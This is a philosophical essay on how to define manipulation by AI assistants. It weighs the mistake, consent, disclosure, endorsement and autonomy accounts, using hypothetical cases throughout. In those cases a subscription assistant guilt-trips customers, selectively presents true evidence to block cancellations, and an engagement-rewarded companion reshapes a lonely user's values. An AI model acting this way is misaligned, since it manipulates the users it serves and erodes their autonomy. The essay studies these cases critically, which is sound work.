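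Noggle (2020) argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgement about what is best. Suppose a mother thinks it would be wrong to buy her child a phone but buys it anyway because she can't face another evening of nagging. Noggle counts her weakness of will as a mistake, like a false belief or an unfitting emotion, so trickery and pressure are both attempts to get someone to make a mistake. He developed this view in a 2025 book as the Mistake Account.

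The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this claim about weakness of will is convincing, and refers readers to Cohen for doubts. One reason for doubt is that the mother might calmly decide that peace at dinner is worth the price of a phone. She would then be acting on her judgement, given how unpleasant her daughter has made refusing. The doctor's patient may also be right to think that a good relationship with his doctor matters more than avoiding a drug he doubts he needs.

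In another of Cohen's cases, a shrewd beggar follows families until he sees a good moment to ask for money. He approaches a father buying expensive chocolates in a shop with his children. The father is in no hurry, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to show his children that the needs of the poor come first. The father gives money, though he would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated him, even though the father acted on his own values and did not fall short of any ideal.

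A defender of the Mistake Account could say that people like the mother are responding sensibly to a burden someone has imposed on them, so their treatment is closer to mild coercion than to manipulation. This reply works better for nagging than for the beggar, who imposed brief embarrassment at most. The defender would probably have to say that the beggar only chose his moment well.

### Whose standard of good reasoning applies?

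Calling someone's reasoning impaired requires a standard of good reasoning, and people disagree about that standard. They could disagree, for example, about whether a customer should feel any guilt about leaving a company that has treated her well. Noggle considers three possible standards: objective ideals, the target's own view of how she ought to think and feel, and the influencer's view of how the target ought to.

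In 1996 Noggle chose to define manipulation from the influencer's point of view, so that a manipulator is someone who tries to lead another person away from what the manipulator regards as the right path. He modeled this on lying, since a liar says what he believes to be false, even if it turns out to be true. The definition also ensures that at least the influencer is in a position to know whether he has acted manipulatively. But it means that a racist who sincerely believes people ought to fear a minority does not manipulate them when he stirs up that fear. Noggle accepts this, and says that we can still condemn the man for his racism. He also admits that outsiders will find it very hard to tell when someone has acted manipulatively, and recommends that people examine their own intentions.

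The recommendation does little to help a company judge its assistant. Neither the designers nor the assistant may have any opinion about how guilty a departing customer should feel. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that standard accounts of manipulation presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, which nobody can identify in many cases of algorithmic curation. If the assistant did have opinions, training might shape them. An assistant that came to believe every customer ought to renew could try to make them all feel guilty for leaving without manipulating anyone by its own standard.

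Using the customer's own standard would avoid that result, but her standard might be a poor one. If she thinks she owes loyalty to any company that has been polite to her, the assistant's guilt trip makes her feel exactly as guilty as she believes she should. The assistant can also change her standard, for example by teaching her to distrust her wish to cancel.

Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which the guilt must actually be warranted, whatever the customer or the assistant thinks. But somebody has to apply the standard, and Noggle notes that reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance. He doubts that objective standards for emotions exist at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there are several kinds of reason, including moral and prudential ones. Which kind is used can reverse the verdict. The message about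 the brother's pictures gives the customer a moral reason to renew, but if only her own interests counted, the same message would lead her astray.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's working definition sets a standard below the ideal. It holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not *sufficiently* engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Cohen argues that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms, such as those that allow people to dress up for interviews, and that no definition can capture all of these norms, which is one reason he treats manipulation as a cluster concept. The best approach for a company is probably to apply an objective standard where the facts are clear, as with the shared memories, and rely on norms for the rest. But people are still working out what software may say to them, and companies that send millions of such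 messages influence those norms.

### The same customer under two rules

Suppose the photo company is choosing between two rules for its assistant. One forbids hidden influence, as Susser and colleagues define it. The other forbids inducing mistakes, as in the Mistake Account, and the company's judge decides objectively what counts as a mistake.

The customer finds the assistant's message about shared memories a little excessive, but she feels guilty and renews. The rule against hidden influence allows this because she saw how the message was influencing her, but the rule against inducing mistakes forbids it because her guilt was unwarranted. If she still believed that cancelling was the better choice, she also made the mistake of acting against her own judgement.

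Suppose the assistant instead sends a plain and accurate explanation of the two plans. It mentions that the free plan holds only 500 photographs before mentioning that it costs nothing, because the company's tests showed that this order raises renewals. The customer took 900 photographs this year and wants to keep them all, so she renews, and she is right to. The order of the facts made the difference to her decision, and she could not easily have noticed this. The message therefore breaks the rule against hidden influence but not the rule against inducing mistakes.

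The company might object that it has to put one of the facts first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same defence for cafeterias, which have to put some food at eye level, and answers it with an example. A passenger on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded train, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The comparison shows that the company can't excuse its choice by saying that some order was unavoidable, but not that the choice was wrong, because the bump made the rival late for his interview, whereas the customer made a good decision.

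Adopting both rules would stop both messages but also block some honest explanations. The judge would also need to know more than a message's wording. Two customers might read the line about shared memories and renew, one because it made her feel guilty and the other because she had just remembered her brother's pictures. The assistant would have induced a mistake in only the first, but the company's records would show the same message and renewal for both.

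## Can consent mark the line?

The photo company wouldn't have to guess what each customer was thinking if it could rely on what she had agreed to. Under the consent criterion, influence is manipulative if a customer hasn't agreed to it and wouldn't if she understood it. Someone who walks into a house is a guest or a trespasser depending on whether the owner agreed, and manipulation might work the same way. Breakey holds that when we try to change people, we should have their consent, or at least use methods we expect they would consent to. Anthropic mentions consent in its definition of deception but not in its definition of manipulation.

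### Ways of agreeing

Suppose a customer tells the assistant in January, "If I try to cancel in a bad mood, argue with me." When she tries to cancel in June, it argues with her. She has given actual consent to this influence.

More often, people consent to a practice and not to each move within it. Poker players don't agree to each bluff, but by sitting down they accept that the others will bluff. People give the same standing consent when they go to a play that will work on their emotions, hire a coach to push them, or book a session with a hypnotherapist. Breakey gives the example of jurors, who know that the rules keep some true information from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. A lawyer who leaves it out therefore doesn't manipulate them. This consent covers only moves that belong to the practice, so a poker player may bluff about his cards but may not falsely tell an opponent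 that her house is on fire.

Hypothetical consent covers cases where nobody could ask. A passenger panics during turbulence, and the man beside her asks about her dog to distract her. He can't explain this first without spoiling the effect, but she would almost certainly agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, doctors reason similarly when they treat an unconscious patient, presuming that the patient would consent if able to. Brandeis University's *Deception in Research* applies the idea to experiments, and generally prohibits researchers from deceiving people who would have refused to take part if fully informed.

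Hypothetical consent is easy to claim. The photo company could say that any customer who knew how often people lose their phones would agree to be frightened into keeping a backup. Whether that is true depends on how informed and calm the company imagines her to be. The more it idealizes her, the less her actual refusal counts. The test then becomes what she would endorse under better conditions, which is a separate criterion.

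### Influence without consent, and manipulation with it

People seldom agree to be argued with. Someone who points out an error in a colleague's budget doesn't ask permission first, and nobody thinks he has manipulated her. A defender of the consent criterion could say that people accept argument in advance by taking part in ordinary conversation. But they can withdraw that acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments about a decision that is entirely another person's, after she has made clear that she doesn't want them. She would still refuse if she understood exactly what he was doing. He is annoying, but he isn't manipulating her. If she gives in at the fortieth argument just to make him stop, perhaps he has manipulated her, but only because he wore her down, since he also lacked her consent for the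 first thirty-nine.

Consent doesn't rule out manipulation either. Suppose a patient asks his doctor to talk him out of smoking, and she mocks the way he smells until he is too ashamed to light a cigarette. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent gives such mockery as an example of pressure that most people would condemn in a clinician, and the patient's request doesn't seem to excuse it. The defender can reply that people always consent to something under a description. "Talk me out of it" describes giving him reasons, so he agreed to the goal but not to being mocked as the means.

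That reply fails if the patient tells his doctor, "Do whatever it takes," and she then invents a shadow on his lung scan. He agreed in the widest terms, but it would be natural to say that she manipulated him at his own request. In this respect manipulation seems more like surgery than like trespass, which requires a lack of consent. A patient who agrees to an operation still gets cut, and his consent only explains why the surgeon may do it. Likewise, if hypnosis bypasses reason when someone uses it on an unwilling stranger, it presumably also does so when a patient agrees to it in a clinic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating emotional drama and misdirection in games as manipulation that isn't wrong at all.

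The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that an autonomous person would not rationally reject every manipulative influence. Her best-known example is romantic love, which often involves much manipulation. Her critics reply that the kinds of manipulation people would accept are not the wrongful kinds. But her claim seems at least coherent, and it would be a contradiction if manipulation were by definition something people would refuse.

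Consent therefore seems more useful for deciding when manipulation is wrong than for defining it. That could still help the photo company, which mainly needs to know which messages to stop.

### The circle

For either purpose, the company must know whether a customer's consent counts. In medicine, consent is valid only if the patient is capable of deciding, has enough information and agrees voluntarily. Since Faden, Beauchamp and King's 1986 book, medical ethicists have widely held that manipulation can make consent invalid. If manipulation is also defined as influence without valid consent, each idea depends on the other and neither can be applied.

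Suppose the assistant writes, "After all these years, you'd trust me to speak up if you were about to make a mistake, wouldn't you?" The customer says yes because saying no would feel unkind. Her answer permits the assistant's later messages only if the assistant didn't manipulate her into giving it. Under the consent criterion, that depends on whether she had agreed to be asked this way. That earlier agreement would have to pass the same test, and so on back to their first conversation.

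In a subtler case from medicine, a doctor might put the hopeful news at both the beginning and the end of a prognosis so that the whole sounds more hopeful. Philosophers still disagree about how far such mild manipulation invalidates the patient's subsequent consent. They can't settle this by checking whether the patient consented, because the validity of that consent is in dispute.

The company could avoid this circularity by explaining what makes consent valid without mentioning manipulation. It might require that nobody lied to the customer, threatened her or rushed her. But this is a list of banned tactics, and the assistant could win her agreement with a tactic that isn't on it, such as the appeal to her kindness. The company might instead require that nobody bypassed or impaired her reason when she agreed, but then it would need the account of impaired reasoning that consent was supposed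 to replace.

### Asking beforehand

A more promising response is to make the moment of consent so simple that a judge needs hardly any theory to assess it. Some placebo researchers have tried this. To separate a drug's chemical effect from the effect of expecting it, they can divide people into four groups. They tell two groups that they are getting the drug and two that they are getting a placebo, and within each pair they tell one group the truth and lie to the other.

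People can't agree to the details of such a lie without being told them, which would spoil it. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, therefore proposed "second order consent", in which people learn before they enrol that the study uses deception. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, call this approach authorised deception and supply wording for a consent form. Participants read that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study and will explain them at the end, and that an independent ethics committee has found the description of the major risks and benefits accurate.

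This doesn't remove the circularity, because someone still has to judge whether the consent form is manipulative. But a committee can judge one page of plain text more reliably than anyone can judge thousands of conversations. Participants also agree before the deception starts, and the committee has no stake in their answer.

Deception can still work on people who have been warned that they might be deceived. Miller and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which students waited for painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had heard that psychologists occasionally use deception were as anxious as the others. In a 1986 experiment, researchers warned half of 68 students that they might be "purposefully misinformed" about the verdict in a rape trial, and the warning did not change how the students assigned responsibility. Psychology students may expect deception anyway, so patients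 could react differently. Miller and colleagues also consider that fewer people might enrol if they knew about the deception. That would suggest that people don't want to be deceived, which is a reason not to deceive them without saying so.

It also matters who does the deceiving. In one study, researchers told 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome that they were testing four proven drugs, when two of the four were placebos. The women's regular doctor carried out the procedure. Miller and colleagues think someone else should carry it out, even when patients have authorised the deception, because patients rely on their own doctors to be truthful. A customer who has asked the photo assistant for help every week for years may rely on it in a similar way.

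### Would it still work if someone explained it?

A company that hasn't asked for consent in advance can still consider what would happen if it told the customer what it was doing. Breakey calls this a "sunlight test", which an influence fails if it cannot work with the target's understanding and consent. The philosopher Alan Strudler similarly thinks someone is manipulated if a chain of events changes her behaviour only because she is unaware of it. Anna fails the test because she could hardly tell Bob that she was leaving out true facts about fetal development and still expect to persuade him.

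This disclosure test avoids the circle because it depends on what a person does once she knows, not on whether her agreement is valid. The company could run the test by adding an explanation to half its messages and comparing renewals. The one-sided comparison would probably stop working if it came with the note, "We left out that you have never used any of these features." The line about shared memories might also do badly if the company admitted choosing it because it makes people feel guilty. But the message that mentions the 500-photograph limit before the price would probably still work, so the disclosure test seems to do better here than a rule against hidden influence.

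Nagging also works when it is disclosed, since announcing it only adds to the pressure. A company that relied on this test alone would stop its one-sided comparisons but could let its assistant ask "Are you sure?" repeatedly.

Announced nudges are harder to interpret. A cafeteria could put up a sign saying, "The fruit is at eye level because people take what they see first," and its customers might go on taking the fruit. Sales would look the same whether customers had read the sign and didn't mind, or knowing about the habit wasn't enough to break it.

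There is some evidence that knowing about an influence does little to weaken it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 432 to 669 people each. They showed participants the text of real political ads, most of which matched the participant's personality, and put a warning about this on half of the matched ads. In the first study, people rated the persuasiveness of unmatched ads 2.47 out of 5 on average, matched ads without a warning 2.68, and matched ads with a warning 2.66.

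Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warning made no practical difference in any of the studies, but their threshold was generous. They treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, although matching an ad to someone's personality added only about 0.15 to 0.2 points. In the third study, the warning removed more than a third of that advantage. They also measured how persuasive people said the ads were, not what people did afterwards, and some participants may have taken the warning as confirmation that an ad suited them. Still, most of the advantage remained in every study, so a company can't assume that people who know about an influence are unaffected by it.

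Harmless behaviour can also fail the disclosure test. The questions about the dog may stop working once the frightened passenger knows why they are being asked, and most jokes stop being funny when explained. A message that fails the test deserves a closer look, but it isn't necessarily manipulative.

### A sentence in the terms of service

Suppose the photo company's terms of service say, "We may personalise our communications to make them more relevant and persuasive." The customer clicked "I agree" when she joined ten years ago. When she complains about the message on shared memories, the company replies that she consented to it.

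She probably never read the sentence. Some philosophers think consent can be valid as long as a person had a fair opportunity to understand, and the company could say it gave her one. But Breakey holds that mentioning a fact only in the fine print, in order to suppress it, still counts as suppressing it. Even a customer who read the sentence might have expected reminders about her holiday albums, not messages based on what makes her feel guilty. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (2021) warns that advertisers can exploit characteristics they have inferred about people without their knowledge or consent. It adds that tailoring comes especially close to manipulation when it targets vulnerabilities such as specific anxieties.

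Courts have used three standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient, and the choice among them would matter here too. Under the first, the company would have to disclose only what is conventional in its industry, and the sentence might be enough. Under the second, it would have to disclose whatever a reasonable customer would find relevant, which would probably include the fact that it picks messages because they stop people from leaving. The third and most demanding standard covers whatever this particular customer would find relevant given her values, which an assistant that has talked to her for years might be able to work out.

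She has also clicked "cancel". A patient can refuse a treatment she has repeatedly accepted, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that nobody can sign away the right to revoke consent to a bodily intrusion. A message is a much smaller intrusion, but it would be odd if her earlier click allowed the company to keep pressing her after she had said she wanted to go. The assistant could still explain the two plans, since giving her honest information isn't manipulative even without her consent.

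The company would have a better claim to consent if it asked a separate question when customers joined, before the assistant had said anything to them. It could ask, "If you try to cancel, may we send you messages chosen because they make similar customers stay?" A consumer group could check the wording, and customers could change their answer later. Some might say yes because they know they cancel things in bad moods. If nearly everyone said no, the company could hardly claim that customers had agreed to the same thing by accepting its terms of service.

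## Can manipulation be defined by what the person would endorse?

Few companies will ask customers in advance which kinds of influence they accept, but a judge can still consider whether a customer would endorse her choice if she had the facts and enough time to think. Tarsney bases his definition of manipulation on this idea.

He calls a statement manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the addressee's behaviour in that choice further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A statement can be any language output, of any length. For example, suppose the photo customer would cancel if the assistant said nothing. A message that tends to make her renew is manipulative if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would consider renewing the worse option for someone in her actual position.

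A person is in semi-ideal conditions when someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to the choice and she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult the choice is. Available information is all information that humanity as a whole can access, such as records on the public internet.

What she would endorse under those conditions can differ from what she would do. If she doesn't know how many photographs she has, it may be sensible to keep her plan for another month and check. Her better-informed self would have no reason to check, but could agree that checking is right for someone who doesn't know.

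### Why the conditions are only semi-ideal

Tarsney's customer is much less idealized than the adviser philosophers often imagine, who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly. She has only public information and limited time, and she may deliberate badly or draw the wrong conclusions from that information.

He keeps the conditions modest so that researchers could actually put people in them, or come close, and see what they choose. Nobody can observe what a person would choose if she were perfectly rational, so judges using that standard would have to rely on their own views about rationality. He concedes that testing even one model his way would take thousands of hours of human work, and proposes automated systems that add context to AI-written statements.

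Tarsney rejects a standard based on what is objectively good for people for a similar reason. An AI that met such a standard might exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise, or hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people reach the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. In practice, the AI's developers or regulators would have to decide when this was benign.

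### Why intent doesn't matter, and why AI gets a stricter rule

Tarsney's definition, like the one in *Alignment of Language Agents*, doesn't require intent. His main reason is the practical one that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. It would also be hard to establish which intentions an AI system had, if any. He doesn't require covertness either, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them and still suffer the effects.

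By this standard, a lot of ordinary human behaviour is manipulative. For example, a car manufacturer might advertise its car's safety award without mentioning that a competitor's car won one from a more credible organisation. Tarsney thinks people can tolerate this from each other because they expect it and adjust for it, and because their abilities are similar enough to limit how much anyone can achieve with selective truths.

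Tarsney doubts that these protections will hold against AI, which can write to millions of people individually and may learn to persuade them very effectively without breaking any ordinary rule of honesty. People may also trust AI too much. Tarsney says he follows navigation apps so blindly that they could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He adds that a strict rule might be enforceable for AI even if it isn't for humans.

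### Good choices for bad reasons

*Alignment of Language Agents* listed bypassing a person's deliberation as one mark of manipulation. Tarsney objects that people might also take a very trustworthy AI's advice without deliberating, and might choose wisely as a result. He thinks what matters is whether people make choices they would endorse on informed reflection.

An awkward consequence of Tarsney's definition is that some guilt trips don't count as manipulative. Suppose the customer would keep her plan if she knew how often people lose their phones, but the assistant sends only its line about shared memories. If she renews, the message has moved her towards the choice she would endorse. A false deadline with the same result wouldn't count as manipulative either, but Tarsney could still call it deceptive, because he defines deceptive statements as those that lead people away from the beliefs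 they would endorse. The guilt trip may meet neither definition, unless it convinces her of something false, such as that the assistant will miss her.

One way to repair this is to ask whether she would endorse the influence as well as the choice. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses a similar question about nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. Some people would rather choose badly by themselves than choose well because of a nudge, so he thinks we should ask whether people are glad they were nudged as well as whether they are glad of what they chose. The customer might be glad she renewed but resent how the assistant got her to do it. But asking whether she would endorse the method is very close to asking whether she would consent to it, so the repaired definition has some of the same problems as hypothetical consent.

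### Honest mistakes

Thormann (2026) argues in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that definitions like Tarsney's fail to separate deception from error. In one case, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John it is Tuesday when it is Monday. He doesn't believe her until she shows him the phone. She has moved him away from what he would believe if he had the relevant information, so her statement is deceptive by Tarsney's definition, although she made an honest mistake. In another, a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists, and it convinces a user by linking to a forum post.

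Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney set out to define deceptive statements, not deception in general, and he doesn't treat these cases primarily as a failure of that account. But similar cases arise for manipulation. Suppose a customer has 300 photographs and would be happy with the free plan. The assistant misreads a price list and tells her that the free plan holds only 50, so she renews her paid plan. By Tarsney's definition the message is manipulative, but most people would call it a mistake.

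Tarsney could accept this, since the customer is just as badly off when the error is innocent. But the company would fix an error by correcting the price list, whereas a tactic the assistant learned from its reward would probably come back in another form. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes that a definition centred on effects on people doesn't emphasise incentives, even though changing a system's incentives could stop it from settling on manipulative behaviour. In principle, an untrained system with random settings could behave in a maximally manipulative way by an extremely unlikely accident.

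Thormann argues that a system that adjusts what it says to a listener's beliefs, and to the evidence she can check, is likely to deceive more successfully than one that produces falsehoods by accident or reflex. A company could use Tarsney's definition to find harmful messages, but it would need to know more about the assistant to predict the assistant's future behavior.

### True information that leads to a worse choice

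Stuart Armstrong argued in 2018 that good explanation and clever manipulation involve the same behaviour, because both simplify, leave out details and emphasise some points over others. The only difference, it seemed to him, was whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. A commenter replied with an example of a person who makes a worse choice because her understanding has improved.

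A woman has to choose between options A and B. She expects A to pay 1 and B to pay 2, but their true values are 1/2 and 2/3. She is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly, so she would choose B. Then someone shows her many true observations of B and none of A.

| | Option A | Option B | Her choice | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1/2 | 2/3 | | |
| Her estimate at first | 1 | 2 | B | 2/3 |
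| Her estimate after the observations | 1 | 2/3 | A | 1/2 |

She loses 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, even though her beliefs are now more accurate. She still overestimates A by 1/2 but no longer overestimates B by 4/3.

A few observations may be enough to mislead her. Suppose she gives her first estimate of B the same weight as a single observation. After n observations that average 2/3, her new estimate is (2 + 2n/3)/(n + 1). Three observations lower it to 1, equal to her estimate of A, and a fourth lowers it to 14/15, so she switches to A. If she could choose repeatedly, she would soon learn about A as well. Once her estimate of B had settled at 2/3, three average results from A would lower her estimate of A to 5/8, assuming the same weights, and she would switch back to B. But she can make some decisions, such as whether to delete an account, only once.

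The photo assistant could do this to a customer who overrates both plans. To get her to renew (option A), it only has to keep telling her about the real drawbacks of the free plan (option B).

This influence is hard to fault under the criterion of bypassing or impairing reason. The customer weighed the evidence correctly, and nobody frightened her or told her anything false. The criterion covers her case only if it also applies to the choice of which evidence to give someone. It would need the same extension to cover the case of Anna, who kept facts about fetal development from Bob.

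Whether this counts as manipulation under the consent criterion depends on what she agreed to. She may have asked to see the observations of B, but she would probably object if she knew that the assistant also had observations of A and had left them out to change her mind.

The influence is most clearly manipulative under the endorsement criterion, because she would endorse B if she had observed both options and had time to think, but what she saw led her to choose A. However, an honest friend who had seen only B's results would also be manipulating her by this criterion. The commenter was more cautious and argued that the influence should count as manipulation if someone did it intentionally.

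Under Tarsney's own version, it counts as manipulation only if the observations of A are public. If the assistant alone has them, they aren't available in his sense, so semi-ideal conditions would include the observations of B and nothing new about A. She would then endorse A, and the assistant would count as having helped her. This is a serious gap, because companies know a lot that isn't on the public internet. The photo company may know from its records that customers like her almost never open their old albums. Tarsney could close the gap by counting whatever the influencer knows as available information.

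### Which version of the person decides?

Information and time can correct a person's beliefs but may leave her values unchanged. If the assistant has spent months persuading the customer that loyalty matters more than money, she may still endorse renewing after a judge gives her all the facts and a quiet weekend to think. The judge has to decide whether to use her values from before those months, her current values, or some other baseline.

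The values a person held before being influenced are a good test of manipulation when she knows what she wants. In Sunstein's (2017) *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication. Reminders from his doctor help him do what he already wanted to do. But Jonathan, another of Sunstein's examples, likes talking on his phone while driving. After vivid warnings, he stops and can no longer imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings led him away from what he wanted beforehand, but few people would call them manipulative.

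A defender of this baseline could say that Jonathan always wanted to stay alive and that the warnings only showed him what followed from that. This seems right, but it doesn't cover people whose basic values change for the better. A customer who has used the assistant for ten years raises a different problem, because the assistant has had a chance to influence everything she now values.

A judge could instead compare her values with those she would have had if the assistant had done nothing. The alignment researcher Max Harms proposed this in 2024 as a stopgap for a mathematical model of corrigibility, roughly an AI's openness to correction by the people it serves. In his model, an AI's score is

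corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment is how much the AI increases a person's power to shape the world through her own actions. Similarity compares the values she is likely to have, given how the AI behaves, with those she would likely have if it did nothing. It ranges from 1 when they are the same to 0 when they don't overlap. For example, an AI that added 10 units of power but reduced similarity to 0.2 would score 2 (10 × 0.2), the same as an AI that added 2 units and did not affect her values (2 × 1).

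Harms himself called this a bad choice, because it discourages the AI from helping people change in ways they would welcome on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He later clarified that he meant people's fundamental values, so the AI could still change someone's afternoon plans by telling her that a shop is closed.

The comparison's baseline also includes everyone else's influence. Suppose a cult would have recruited the customer if the AI had done nothing. An AI that protected her would make her values less like those she would otherwise have had, so its similarity score would fall. Harms agreed with this objection and added that in the extreme the AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have influenced them without it. He suggested comparing values over a short period, as if the AI had frozen for a minute, which would let it defend her when she asked.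 But an assistant hardly changes anyone's values in a minute, so this version might let it change them slowly. Harms has since discarded the model because of a separate flaw in how it measures power.

People's values would not necessarily develop well if the AI left them alone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises the possibility that users would have become more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised without the system. A designer who uses those shifts as the standard is making a value judgement, although it looks like a technical choice.

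### Approval that the influence produced

Asking people afterwards seems to avoid these hypothetical comparisons. The economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They meant this as a limit on paternalism, not a definition of manipulation, but one could adapt it to call an influence manipulative if the person would not judge herself better off as a result.

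It isn't obvious when she should make this judgement, or how well informed she should be. The economist Robert Sugden argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the test in their book *Nudge*, and that the book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. As Sunstein describes them, one interpretation concerns people with self-control problems, and the other relies on latent preferences that biases keep people from acting on.

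People may also approve of whatever happens to them. In Sunstein's example, a system automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she prefers it. She would have preferred an expensive plan with better coverage if the system had enrolled her in that instead. Thomas, who is seriously ill, would likewise accept his doctor's advice to have an operation or to refuse it, if the doctor presented the recommended choice as avoiding a loss. Sunstein concludes that the test cannot decide such cases without directly assessing people's welfare, although it still rules out results that people dislike. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same difficulty with life-changing experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they chose.

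This is a much bigger problem when the influencer wants a particular answer. If the photo assistant makes the customer devoted to the service, her later approval shows only that the influence worked. Sunstein acknowledges the worry by quoting the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother after the state has broken him.

A test that requires approval both before and after the influence would be better than one that requires only later approval. Pettigrew imagines someone who prefers to remain childless but whose government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of later approval, but he would have rejected it beforehand.

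The combined test can still fail, as in another of Pettigrew's cases. A woman values becoming a parent at 128 and remaining childless at 120. If she adopts, her values will change, and she will rate being a parent at 12 and being childless at 8. She would therefore approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after adopting, even though it would replace a life she values at 120 with one she would value at 12.

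Pettigrew proposes that she should choose on behalf of all her selves and give each some weight. If her present self counts for three-quarters and her future self for one-quarter, being a parent scores 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99. Remaining childless scores 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. The same weights give a different result for the man who was glad to have adopted. He values being a parent at 8 beforehand and 128 afterwards, so being a parent scores 38, against 12 for remaining childless. Pettigrew therefore accepts that the government may nudge him.

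That makes the method a poor defence against manufactured approval. Suppose the photo customer values cancelling at 12 and renewing at 8. With the same weights, renewing scores higher if the assistant can make her future self value it at more than 24, and a stronger attachment raises its score further. Pettigrew lets people ignore a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but being too fond of a photo service isn't abhorrent. She could give that self less weight, though he thinks she would normally owe it some.

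### After long reflection

The remaining option is to define manipulation by what the customer would conclude if she could reflect for as long as she liked in good conditions. An influence would be manipulative if it pushed her away from those conclusions, and advice if it brought her closer. This definition handles some of the earlier cases well, since she would probably welcome a conversation about philosophy and reject the cult. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, although he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it and doubts that manipulation has any precise definition he could use.

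A judge's conclusions about what someone would endorse on reflection depend on what counts as reflecting well. Pettigrew describes someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. The extra £60 would make him happier in retirement than it does now, but he cares so little about his distant future that he prefers to keep the money. Some theorists think it is irrational to discount the future this steeply. They would remove the discounting from his idealised self, who would then welcome a nudge to save more. Others would leave it in, and his idealised self would reject the nudge. The judge therefore has to choose a theory of rationality before she can work out what he would endorse. Tarsney used semi-ideal conditions to avoid this kind of dispute.

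There may also be no settled preferences for reflection to uncover. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein judge nudges by people's "purified" preferences, although behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options. Mary might reflect for years and settle on either health plan, depending on whether she first read about ruinous hospital bills or overpriced insurance. An AI that chose her reading could influence which plan she settled on, then truthfully tell her that it had helped her decide through reflection.

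For a single message, it often makes little difference which version of the customer is the baseline, because one remark about shared memories is unlikely to change what she cares about. The choice matters far more when an assistant talks to someone for months. A company could then start from the values the person had before meeting the assistant, and allow only changes the person would have accepted if they had understood how those changes would happen. Jonathan would probably have agreed to look at the facts about phones and crashes, but the customer would hardly have agreed to let the assistant teach her to distrust her own judgement. Under this rule, her present approval isn't enough, because how she came to approve also matters, as in historical theories of autonomy.

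## Does an appeal to autonomy only move the vagueness?

Suppose Denise talks to an AI companion every evening for eight months. The company rewards the companion for long conversations, and Denise stays longest when they talk about animals in captivity. The companion returns to the subject when she is lonely, praises her when she is angry about zoos, and moves on when she has doubts. She now gives her weekends and a third of her pay to a campaign to close every zoo, and she has never been happier with who she is.

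Many people would say that the companion has undermined Denise's autonomy. To apply that idea, a judge has to know what makes a conviction someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two kinds of condition that philosophers propose for autonomy. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control, which Denise seems to have. Authenticity conditions require that her desires and values be in some sense her own, and theories differ most over these.

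### One convert under three theories

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. For Frankfurt, people act freely when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire they act on. Gerald Dworkin built an account of autonomy on the same idea. Denise wants to close the zoos and is glad that she wants to, so her desire easily meets the condition that she endorse it.

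On a historical theory, whether the desire is Denise's own depends on how she came to have it. John Christman, who developed one such theory in the early 1990s, holds roughly that a desire is someone's own if she accepts how it arose, or would accept it if she paid attention. If Denise would be appalled to read a record of when the companion brought up zoos, her devotion fails this test.

Substantive theories also look at what a person values, and relational theories look at her dealings with other people. Some of these theories hold that a person isn't autonomous if someone else controls her life, even if she gladly agreed to it. A judge using such a theory would ask whether Denise still sees friends who disagree with her and whether she decides for herself where her money goes.

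The three theories give different verdicts when the details of her case change.

| Denise after eight months | Endorsement | History | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is glad to care about zoos but appalled at how the companion influenced her. She has kept her friends and manages her own money. | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| She is glad to care, has read the record and doesn't mind. She has dropped her friends and lets the companion decide what she gives. | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous |
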